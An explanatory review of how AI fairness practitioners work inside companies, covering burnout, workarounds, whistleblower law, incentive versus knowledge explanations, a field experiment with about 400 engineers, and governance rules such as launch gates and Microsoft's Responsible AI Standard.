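There is good evidence that fairness specialists burn out, but nobody knows how common it is. The studies mostly rely on people's own descriptions, and they do not compare these specialists with other technology workers, who also face deadlines and layoffs. Contact with like-minded colleagues seems to help. One engineer used the company directory to find people with similar concerns, started discussion groups and felt much more "grounded" as a result.

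### Ways around the limits

Many practitioners avoid open conflict by fitting fairness into something their colleagues already want. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how 23 practitioners at 17 companies did this. Seventeen gave interviews and twelve attended workshops, including six who did both. All of them had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so they were probably better than most practitioners at working around obstacles.

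One data scientist had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. Its product teams already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before every launch, so the data scientist's team worked with the privacy team to add some fairness questions to it. Deng and colleagues call this approach "piggybacking". Because the assessment was mandatory, nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in. People from elsewhere in the company then began asking to work on fairness.

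Product managers in the same study used numbers to get engineers' attention. One scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any model without an analysis of fairness or explainability, because engineers "just don't like low scores." Such a score can persuade a team to check for fairness, but the team might raise it just by producing an analysis, without fixing any unfairness it finds.

Choosing different words can also help. The interviewee who avoided the word "fairness" and talked about better products also learned as much of the product teams' jargon as she could. A machine-learning researcher in the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues worried that software for identifying people in photographs would lead to bias and surveillance, but he told his managers that the team had too few staff for the project. They agreed to an easier project, checking whether two photographs showed the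 same person.

Other practitioners look for allies. The trust and safety worker would ask whether anyone on a product team "just tends to have a lot of influence", then work with the team's manager and an engineer to decide who should hear his results. The card game in the 2024 study by Widder and colleagues helped some participants find colleagues who shared their concerns. One man told his team for the first time that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. But participants spoke freely partly because the products were imaginary, and one warned that people become defensive when discussing their own projects.

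Some ethics workers try to make automated fairness tools as easy to use as possible, so that busy teams will adopt them. Others teach their colleagues. A machine-learning engineer at a small start-up wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and it later became standard reading for new employees. Designers and product managers ran workshops where engineers could compare their models' errors with what users had experienced. These efforts have to be repeated often. When one designer scheduled another workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already found the answer at the last one.

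### Real changes or a hidden problem?

The best argument for workarounds is that users benefit now, while a campaign to change the whole company might take years or fail. Some workarounds also last. The fairness questions stay on the privacy form even if the data scientist leaves, and new employees can read the start-up's introduction without knowing who wrote it.

Most of the other methods depend on particular people. Suppose a specialist works with ten product teams. She persuades three of the four managers she gets on well with to repair a gap, but only one of the other six. Four products improve, and users of the remaining six are left with a problem that may be just as serious. If she leaves, her successor has to win over all ten managers again. Ali and colleagues found that results varied in practice with office politics, personal interests and how well people got on.

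Workarounds can also hide the need for fairness work. If the specialist finds ten gaps in a year and gets six fixed by reporting them as ordinary quality problems, the company's records show six routine repairs and no sign that fairness work achieved anything. Her managers then have little reason to agree when she asks for another engineer. The four gaps she could not present as quality problems remain, and they probably affect the smallest groups.

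Using another team's process also has risks, because privacy reviewers may want to restrict the data that a fairness check needs. The data scientist who used the privacy form doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior leaders to provide more resources for fairness. Everyone in the study who attached fairness work to privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and many small firms have no comparable procedure.

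Practitioners also had doubts about scores. One product manager always showed engineers something quantitative but did not think numbers were necessarily the best way to represent fairness. The study did not test whether any of these methods made products fairer. It provides good evidence that workarounds can get fairness onto a team's agenda, but much weaker evidence about what happens to users. On balance, a practitioner with no authority has good reason to use workarounds, especially if they lead to a required question or a written procedure. An employer that relies on them has no assurance that its users will be treated fairly.

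### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Workarounds are little help to a practitioner whose employer knows about a problem and refuses to fix it. If she reports it to the authorities or the press, her legal protection as of December 2026 depends mainly on where she works and whether the problem breaks a law. The table applies the main rules to the voice assistant that gets twice as many words wrong for speakers of African American English.

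| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Would it cover the voice assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal laws | Depends on the law | Breaches of particular laws, such as bans on discrimination in employment and credit | Probably not |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Only if the employee reasonably believes the gap is illegal |
| California's AI safety law | Certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks and breaches of that law | Almost certainly not |
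| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Only if the gap breaches a listed law |

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. They describe how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

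Workers who raise some equity concerns are better protected because discrimination is already illegal in several fields. Federal law forbids employers to punish workers for opposing employment discrimination, which could cover someone who objects to a biased tool her company uses to screen its own job applicants. The law also protects staff at financial firms who report breaches of consumer finance law, including the ban on discrimination in lending. But no federal law clearly requires a voice assistant to work equally well for everyone.

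California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unequal error rates will hardly ever meet that definition, and most fairness specialists would not qualify anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. Congress could weaken the law further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, though the effect on whistleblowers would depend on the final wording.

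In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to look for bias in their data, but its requirements take effect in stages, and ordinary voice assistants do not count as high-risk. The Directive also covers breaches of consumer and data protection law, but not of the EU's laws against discrimination. National governments can extend it to other areas of law, so protection varies between countries.

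Even when a law applies, an employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The EU Directive makes retaliation easier to prove for workers whose reports it covers. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

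## Whether incentives are the cause

Practitioners mostly blame their employers when equity work goes undone. They may describe the obstacles accurately and still be wrong about the main cause. If the company behind the voice assistant offered its team a large bonus and unlimited time to close the gap for speakers of African American English, the gap might still remain. The engineers might not know how to close it, or might think the problem was not theirs to solve. It might also remain because nobody could agree on what a fair assistant would do, or because a fix would take away something users valued more.

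These explanations predict different results when an employer changes one thing at a time.

| Main obstacle | Employer starts rewarding equity work | Employer offers training in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Staff do much more of it | Little changes |
| Lack of knowledge | Staff try, but make mistakes | Staff do it much better |
| No agreed goal | Teams pursue whichever goal is easiest | Staff understand the disagreement but can't settle it |
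| Costs that outweigh the benefits | Fairness improves, but users lose something they value more | Little changes |
| Practitioners' view of their job | Some do it for the reward, while others still leave it to specialists | Little changes, unless they come to see their job differently |

### What practitioners know

Fairness work is technically difficult, and many engineers have never studied it. An engineer who has never heard of equalized odds won't measure it, even if she has plenty of time.

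Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of their 161 studies report a lack of expertise or training, even among people whose job includes responsible AI. About as many studies report that companies give the work low priority, so counting studies can't show which problem matters more. At least 81 studies must report both problems, because two groups of 121 add up to 81 more than the total of 161.

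Some of the mistakes are basic. In one 2022 study in the review, practitioners tried to prevent bias by deleting people's sex from the data. But a model can often infer sex from other details, such as a career break, so the bias may remain while the team loses the information it needs to measure it.

Software can only partly help people who lack this knowledge. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would develop a model. Participants who did not already know a fairness toolkit worked on one task, took a tutorial, and then worked on another. The toolkits made people more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, but did not make them think more about harms the metrics miss or whether anyone should build the system at all. Many practitioners ran every available metric without understanding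 what it meant. The exercise had no launch date, so pressure from an employer can't fully explain the mistakes. But Balayn and colleagues also found that organisational incentives, along with training and personal background, shaped how people used the toolkits.

Employers have some control over what their staff know. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had created training for practitioners. Most had learned about responsible AI at work, often by searching for material themselves. One program manager relied partly on whichever academics were prominent on Twitter. Another participant said new employees might not find their company's own courses because they wouldn't know to search for "responsible AI". University teaching was also limited. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 200 university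 AI courses in which only 12% of syllabuses mentioned an ethics topic.

The available training mostly taught people to use toolkits or follow company procedures. Many participants wanted to learn more about how AI systems affect people in society, but this could conflict with their employers' priorities. All 16 participants already had some experience with responsible AI, so a typical engineer probably knows less than they did.

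Privacy is a useful comparison. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often lack a basic understanding of technical methods for protecting privacy, yet privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. The reviewers attribute this ranking to privacy law. People can evidently prioritise something before they know how to do it well, although their first attempts may be poor.

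### Whether there is a clear task

The disagreement about fairness is partly mathematical, and no bonus can remove it. Take the lender from earlier, with one group in which 60% of applicants would repay a loan and another in which 30% would. Suppose its system satisfies equalized odds. In both groups it approves a share *a* of the people who would repay and a share *b* of those who would not. The approval rates are then

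Group 1: 0.6a + 0.4b

Group 2: 0.3a + 0.7b

When two groups repay at different rates, a lending system that satisfies equalised odds can also satisfy demographic parity only if it is equally likely to approve applicants who would repay and applicants who would not. Such a system would be useless to the lender. An engineer told to "make it fair" therefore has to choose between the two measures, and she may not have the authority to do so.

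If uncertainty about what equity means were the main obstacle, equity work should stall even where nobody is trying to make a profit. The city government with an Equity Office fits this prediction, since its employees disagreed about what equity meant. For *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 23 AI practitioners and observed another in an industry laboratory. They relied on intuition and rules of thumb to handle uncertainty inherent in their work. Generative AI has made this harder because a chatbot can write almost anything about almost anyone, whereas a loan system gives one of two answers. Several studies in the 2026 review found that practitioners struggled to define fair output.

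Disagreement about fairness can explain why companies run different tests, but it doesn't explain well why some run none. In speech recognition, engineers already have a standard measure, word error rate, and few people, if any, think recognisers should be less accurate for Black speakers. Yet most developers' evaluations ignore accents. Lenders disagree about how to test for discrimination, but all those that Black and colleagues studied had a required procedure.

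### What fairness work costs users

A delayed launch withholds a useful product from everyone, including the people it serves worst. Suppose the voice assistant has a million users, 5% of whom speak African American English. A week's use is worth 10 points to most users but only 6 to these speakers, because of the errors. If the launch is delayed by one week to fix the errors, users lose 9.8 million points in total. If the errors remain, these speakers lose 200,000 points a week. The fix would take 49 weeks to make up for the delay. A product manager who launches on time might therefore be serving users well, and a stronger incentive to delay would make users worse off overall.

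This calculation treats a point as equally valuable whoever receives it. Someone concerned with equity would object that the same people keep bearing the loss. The calculation also leaves out a third option, launching on time and finishing the repair four weeks later, which would be better for users than either of the others if the company actually finished the repair.

Some survey evidence suggests that users would accept less fairness in return for other benefits. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI practitioners and a sample of the public matched to the US census. After excluding inattentive respondents, they had 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public. When the public chose the five most important of twelve values, 76% included safety, and performance, privacy and accountability were each included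 by more than 60%. The public was almost evenly split when fairness conflicted with performance. Most respondents put privacy ahead of fairness, which matters because fairness checks often need sensitive data.

Across all the groups surveyed, people favoured fairness over performance for bank loans and advertising, but performance over fairness for medical diagnosis and film recommendations. Women and Black respondents rated fairness as more important than other respondents did. An even split among the public therefore doesn't settle what a company owes the people its product fails.

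Concern about bias can also do harm. In an experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), arguments that algorithmic bias was unavoidable led managers to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities.

The cost of delay probably explains some of the decisions practitioners complain about, especially those made days before a launch. It is a much weaker explanation for why teams skip checks that would have caused no delay if started earlier.

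### Whose job practitioners think it is

An engineer can refuse equity work on principle. Nobody elected her to decide how banks should distribute loans, and a society might reasonably want legislators to decide this. *Atomist or holist* (Greene, 2023) describes data scientists as divided over such questions, with a vocal group defending the ideal that science should be neutral about values. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) notes a continuing dispute over whether programmers are responsible for the social consequences of what they build.

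If this attitude were the main obstacle, practitioners should care noticeably less about fairness than other people do. The results of a survey by Jakesch and colleagues were mixed. Practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did in specific situations, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they were more likely to rank it among their five most important values and to choose it over performance. This last difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for politics, demographics and experience.

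Such small differences can't explain much neglect. However, 156 of the 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people interested in ethics. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that we can learn little from the survey about how people reason when their values conflict. An engineer may sincerely rank fairness first and still assume that another team is handling it.

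Employers can also create the attitude that equity is not a developer's job. *Excuses, excuses* argues that the market treats AI developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and so lets them avoid thinking about their responsibilities. Someone who says "that's not my job" may be stating their own belief or repeating what a manager has said. Researchers could separate the two by following people as they change employers.

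### An experiment with about 400 engineers

Very few studies have changed engineers' circumstances to see what happens. The most informative is the field experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). About 80% of the participants were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a research university, and 31% of the bootcamp group had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelance engineers through an online platform.

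Everyone had to build a system that predicted people's mathematics test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. They applied their systems to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender, to test directly for discrimination.

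The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received data with a realistic flaw, in which the selection of people was biased against women.

| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less bias, more hours of work and a stronger response to rewards |
| Biased | None | The comparison group |
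| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, but mainly from steadier predictions and not from less bias |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language technical guide | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. In their preregistered plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) randomly assigned students a high or low accuracy threshold for passing the assignment and randomly varied how much extra credit they could earn for further improvement. The plan offered freelancers prizes and bonuses for accuracy.

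Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. One-third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more with good data, so people are more willing to put it in. This suggests another reason why engineers might seem indifferent to fairness. They may have concluded, correctly, that more work on poor data would achieve little.

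The researchers' four-page summary gives the direction of the other effects but not their size. The reminder's effect on accuracy doesn't show whether it reduced bias. Apart from unavoidable noise, a model's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how erratic the predictions are. If a model underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average and its predictions have a standard deviation of 20, its error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and reduces the standard deviation to 15, the error falls to 100 + 225 = 325. The model is much more accurate, but it still underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average.

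The results for the technical guide partly support the idea that lack of knowledge is the obstacle. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but those who did not understand it produced worse systems than engineers who had received only the reminder. Engineers received the guide at random, but those who understood it may have been better engineers anyway. Handing out instructions was not enough, even when grades or money depended on the result.

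The experiment found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased systems. This counts against the idea that biased individuals are the main problem, though the result for minorities is weak because only about 5% of participants were Black or Latino. Mixed-gender teams still had an advantage. Two men's prediction errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more error than averaging two men's.

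The rewards in this experiment were unusually favourable to fairness. The researchers scored each system on a representative group, so an engineer who got women's scores wrong lost marks. Product teams often work with tests that barely register such errors, and they have other targets to meet. The experiment therefore shows that good incentives for engineers can't make up for bad data, but does not test what happens when fairness conflicts with launching a product. In a company, someone else with their own incentives usually decides whether to pay for better data. The results probably apply best to junior engineers with a well-defined task, since most participants were students completing an assignment.

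### Whether awareness has changed practice

Lack of awareness does not seem to be the main reason practitioners neglect equity, because if it were, rising awareness should have solved much of the problem. The best evidence comes from Vaast's study, *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, based on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Developers interviewed in both years saw attitudes shift, but the study's main subject is moral ambivalence, the experience of finding reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. This ambivalence can leave developers unsure what to do about a problem even as they become more aware of it.

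Awareness has risen in other studies too. A 2024 survey by Oldfield found that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than in the 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, although the two surveys recruited people differently. Yet through 2025, studies kept reporting that fairness had low priority and that practitioners lacked knowledge about it, which suggests that awareness alone did not solve these problems. Practitioners' complaints are an imperfect measure, though, because people who know more about fairness may also notice more of what their employer leaves undone.

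When practitioners changed how they worked, their employers had often changed something too. In early studies, practitioners who documented their models and data usually did so on their own initiative, and many teams kept no such records. Two more recent studies found that good documentation had become part of some people's performance targets, and that these people kept doing it even though it was laborious. Another found that checking for fairness had become a habit for some developers, especially where their organisation helped them learn to use toolkits. These examples fit the claim about incentives, but the studies did not compare these staff with similar staff whose targets stayed the same.

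Practitioners' awareness of responsible AI may itself depend on their employers. Several US and British studies quote practitioners who did not realise that responsible AI mattered until their company introduced a policy on it.

### What interviews can miss

Most of the evidence that incentives are the cause comes from interviews, and people who give interviews about fairness tend to care about it. Balayn and colleagues did not pay their participants, who typically joined to learn more about algorithmic harms and to help science. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. Interviewees who care about fairness have little reason to name a lack of commitment as the obstacle. Engineers who think equity is somebody else's job are the least likely to volunteer, so interviews probably understate how common that view is.

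People also notice some obstacles more easily than others. A practitioner remembers her manager refusing a budget but may never discover that she used the wrong metric. The people who deleted sex from their data could have told an interviewer that they had dealt with gender bias. Self-reports are therefore likely to exaggerate the importance of incentives compared with gaps in knowledge. Self-reports also let people explain unfinished work in a way that reflects well on them.

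Ali and colleagues found when recruiting interviewees that confidentiality also affects who can speak. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. They may understate the problem if the most secretive companies treat equity work worst, but they may overstate it if former employees, who are often freer to talk, are more critical than those who stayed.

Executives are largely missing from the research, although they set many of the incentives. Deng and colleagues describe one exception, a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. It found that organisations struggled to apply published responsible AI guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not match the stages of developing a system. Practitioners, by contrast, point to executives' priorities. Both accounts may be accurate, but each group places the problem outside its own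 control. Interviews with executives could help show whether they neglect equity by accident or have decided that it isn't worth the cost.

### How the explanations combine

Closing a gap between groups usually requires someone who knows how to do it, a team that agrees on a goal, somebody who accepts the job, and a company that provides time and data. If each of these four conditions held in half of all teams, independently of the others, only about 6% of teams would meet all four. Fixing incentives so that every company provided the time and data would raise the share to 12.5%, and training everyone as well would raise it to 25%. Either remedy alone would look disappointing, even though both address a real obstacle.

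In practice the conditions are not independent. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025), a study of the use of a data ethics framework, found that limited guidance and organisational barriers together left individuals responsible for getting results from it. An employer that wants equity work can remove several obstacles by paying for training, choosing a measure and assigning the job to someone, but even a well-informed engineer can't approve her own budget. Employers' decisions therefore probably have more influence than any of the other causes, and there is good reason to doubt that individual prejudice or indifference explains most of the neglect.

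It is less certain that incentives matter more than knowledge. Practitioners made serious mistakes in an exercise with no launch date, and most of the engineers given the technical guide in the experiment did not follow it, even though their grades or pay depended on accuracy. Better incentives would also leave some disputes unresolved. A lender would still have to choose between measures of fairness, and some repairs would still delay products that people want.

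## Company rules that make equity an organisational duty

An employer sets budgets, schedules and targets, so it can remove several obstacles to equity work by changing its rules. Practitioners and researchers have proposed at least six such changes. Each would take power, money or time from someone, usually the people who now decide when a product launches.

| Proposal | Constraint it removes | Who gives something up |
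|---|---|---|
| Launch gate, a review that a product must pass before release | Product teams can ignore fairness results | Product managers lose sole control of the launch date |
| Power to stop a product | Specialists can only advise | Executives lose the last word |
| Named owner with a budget | Nobody has the duty or the money to fix a gap | Other projects lose engineers and funds |
| Equity in performance targets | Staff gain little from equity work | Product teams have less time for their other targets |
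| Early review | Specialists hear about problems too late | Product managers share their plans sooner |
| Review board | A specialist faces a product team alone | Senior staff give their time, and teams wait for decisions |

### Launch gates and early review

Suppose the specialist has reported that the voice assistant's error rate is 20% for speakers of African American English and 10% for everyone else. The product manager can launch anyway unless the company has a launch gate, which holds the launch until the team has closed the gap or someone senior has signed an exception. With the gate in place, he needs a good fairness result to launch on time, so he has a reason to ask for the check early and lend engineers to it.

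Most of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 hoped that companies would require a responsible AI review before releasing new features. Some companies now do. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, 18 of whom worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. Where procedures were most developed, a product went through several checkpoints, and specific people had to approve each stage. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best results.

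These compulsory reviews often began as optional ones. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, until leaders required it. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that leaders' support matters more for rules like this than for technical tools, which a specialist can often introduce with only the product team's agreement.

A release gate has little effect if the launch date can't move. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures joined a major project three months before launch and received the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, specialists added a fairness metric to the system that engineers used to compare versions of a product. One of them said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." The interviewees generally had much more control over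 measuring problems than over fixing them.

Reviewers also allowed some products to be released with known problems. They required essential changes before release and agreed with the product team that others would follow over the next few releases. That can be sensible, since a delay withholds the product from everyone. But once the voice assistant is on sale, its team has new features to build and can easily postpone the remaining fixes. The company could prevent this by refusing to release the next version until the team had made them.

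Early review would give teams more ways to fix problems. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams nearly always considered responsible AI at the very end of development, so the interviewee had learned to suggest fixes that still worked at that stage and spent less time recommending new data. Early review requires product managers to share their plans, but another interviewee said these managers sometimes kept release dates secret even from colleagues preparing evaluations.

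Some early reviews will be wasted on projects that the company cancels before launch. The company could limit this waste by keeping the first review short and asking only which groups are at risk and what data the team will need to test for them.

### Power to stop a product

A company can hold a product back until it is good enough, but some products may not be worth building at all. At Rakova and colleagues' workshop with people from industry, universities, government and civil society, several of the 13 groups said a company should first ask whether a task needs AI and whether using it is appropriate, and that work must stop if the answer is no.

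These groups wanted vetoes at many levels, including for internal oversight committees, board members and outside investors. The most important condition was that nobody could overrule a veto because of other considerations. They also wanted to include individual employees by protecting whistleblowers, although this only makes it safer to object and doesn't give employees a veto.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe a dispute in which a veto would have mattered. An ethics team feared misuse of a generative AI product and wanted it to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team saw responding to such requests as an exciting feature to sell. It kept the feature and conceded the ethics team's stricter limits only in other parts of the product.

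A veto that nobody can overrule also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose 20 products a year reach the person who holds the veto, and four of them are harmful enough to stop. If she recognises 90% of the harmful products and wrongly rejects 10% of the others, she will stop an average of 3.6 harmful products and 1.6 acceptable ones a year. Almost a third of her vetoes would be mistakes. The company could allow appeals based only on new evidence about a product's effects. This would correct some mistakes and still meet the workshop's main condition, because a launch date or sales forecast could not overturn a veto.

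Some ethics workers don't want to make the final decision. Several people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as giving product managers accurate information. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

The workshop groups warned that their proposals depended on one another. For example, they suggested regular meetings where employees could discuss the company's values, but expected people to speak openly only if the company protected them from retaliation. A veto also depends on other measures. Without early review, its holder may have to throw away a year's work, and without engineers to run tests, she has little evidence for the decision. The participants were already interested in responsible AI and were discussing an imaginary company, so the workshop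 offers useful ideas but doesn't show that a veto works.

### Owners, budgets and targets

When a company names an owner for equity, colleagues know whose job it is. One interviewee in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had worked on an ethics team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but "no actual responsibility for any product." The team had to search the company for products to work on. Under an ownership rule, one person would be responsible for the voice assistant's error gap and have the money and engineers to close it.

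Choosing who should be responsible for an equity gap is difficult. A product manager controls the schedule but benefits from playing down a problem that could delay the launch. A fairness specialist has less reason to do so but usually can't order a fix. The company could make the product manager responsible for closing the gap and the specialist responsible for measuring it. This would work best if the specialist didn't report to the product manager.

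Companies also need to know which models they have. Several interviewees found that records were incomplete, or that nobody understood a whole model because its original developers had left. An inventory of models is tedious to build, and product teams rarely make time for it. Without an inventory, a company may not realise that a model has no owner.

Ahlawat and colleagues recommend giving ethics teams their own engineers. Such teams can set their own timetables, and product teams are more willing to cooperate when they don't have to lend staff. But a separate budget still depends on executives. Several interviewees were laid off before or after their interviews, and one said that an ethics team's work "can be wiped out overnight."

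Performance targets can win cooperation from product teams that have no other reason to help. Joint targets helped some ethics teams get more consistent cooperation from product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues advise companies to include these targets in the product team's usual goals and to divide long projects into short stages, because product teams tend to plan two weeks to three months ahead. The voice assistant's team might recruit 100 more speakers in one quarter and retrain the model in the next, and so get credit for work that takes more than one quarter. The last target would have to be the error rate, or the team could meet every target without improving the assistant.

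### Checklists and review boards

Checklists are easy to adopt because they require few resources and take almost no power from anyone. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist that covered a product from the first idea to changes after launch. The study found that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who were already arguing for fairness. The researchers also warned that people could misuse a checklist that did not suit their needs, and that its effect would depend on the organisation's culture. They did not test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer products.

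A review board can consider questions that a checklist misses. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 technical staff from companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. Financial organisations had thorough procedures for checking their models, and health organisations made extensive use of review boards. The researchers concluded that algorithm review boards were among the more effective forms of internal governance, but that institutional review boards, which approve research on people, were not enough on their own.

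Support from leaders and a connection to existing compliance procedures seemed to matter most to a board's success, while financial pressure was the greatest difficulty. Banks and hospitals already have compliance departments that can delay a project, so a new board there can rely on their authority, but a board at a software company may have to build its own. However, 17 interviews aren't enough to establish how well boards work in general, and technical staff may not know what happened to users after a board's decision.

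### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft combines several of these measures in its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems. The details below describe version 2 (Microsoft, 2022), which the company published in June 2022 and has since rewritten.

Errors in speech recognition helped shape those rules. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found much higher error rates for African American speakers in five speech recognisers, including Microsoft's. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) said that the Standard recorded the approach the company had followed to improve its speech-to-text technology. The company said it had learned to involve experts early and had needed to work out how to collect data from communities respectfully.

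One of the Standard's fairness goals was to give different demographic groups a similar quality of service. It applied wherever Microsoft could reduce a difference by building the system differently. A team building a voice assistant, for example, would first have listed the groups at risk of worse service, including combinations such as older speakers of African American English. Microsoft asked teams to rank these groups on its assessment form and explain what fairness meant for each. Teams then had to check whether their data covered the groups and collect more where it did not.

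Next, the team had to choose its measures and set a maximum difference between groups. It could also set a minimum performance level for every group. Suppose the team decided that no group's error rate should exceed 15% and that no two groups should differ by more than 5 percentage points. If two groups had error rates of 20% and 10%, the assistant would miss both targets, and the team would have to reconsider its training data and model design.

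The assistant might still have launched with a gap, but the team had to identify any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups might get worse service. Microsoft therefore expected some products to go on sale without meeting their fairness targets. Disclosure helps a business decide whether to buy a speech recogniser, but the people it misunderstands may be that business's customers or employees, who had no part in the decision. Teams also set their own targets, so a less ambitious team could have allowed a gap of 12 points and still met its target.

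| Situation under the 2022 rules | What the team had to do | Who else was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Complete an impact assessment and get it approved | Reviewers chosen under the division's compliance process |
| Before each new release stage, and at least once a year | Update the assessment | Reviewers |
| The product met the definition of a "Sensitive Use" | Report it and follow any extra requirements | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
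| The product missed a fairness target | Reconsider the design, then document and disclose any remaining gap | A company lawyer, on how to handle trade-offs |

The impact assessment gave reviewers power at the start, because a team needed their approval before development, but their power over a missed fairness target was less clear. For some other goals, such as human oversight, a team that missed its release criteria had to agree on a plan with its reviewers, and with the Office of Responsible AI if the product was a Sensitive Use. The quality-of-service goal had no equivalent step. The Standard's accountability rules also did not name anyone to settle disagreements between a team and its reviewers.

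Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's rewritten Standard, which has core requirements for all AI models, platforms and applications, and extra ones for particular situations such as AI agents. The Office of Responsible AI still works with product teams on Sensitive Uses, which are systems that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get healthcare first would qualify, but an ordinary voice assistant probably would not.

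Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council, which includes vice-presidents from every part of the business and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Responsible AI leaders also report to a board committee. Specialists can therefore reach people who outrank any product manager, but quarterly meetings are too infrequent to settle most disputes in the last weeks before a launch. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

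Outsiders can verify only part of this system. They can read the 2022 rules and the documents Microsoft publishes for customers, and they can test its public products. Microsoft reports that it carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses. But its account of these reviews doesn't give the number of products it refused, delayed or changed, so the totals don't show how strict the reviews were.

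The published case studies give more detail, though little of it is about equity. For two image generators, Microsoft lists violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks and explains how it tested for them. It doesn't say whether the generators portrayed different groups fairly. The company has added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal collection, but the case study gives no results from them.

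### Whether any of these rules reduce disparities

None of these studies measured whether a rule reduced disparities between groups. They report what practitioners did, wanted or believed, and Microsoft's figures are counts of reviews. A company might introduce all six measures without narrowing the error gap. For this reason, Ahlawat and colleagues call for research into cause and effect.

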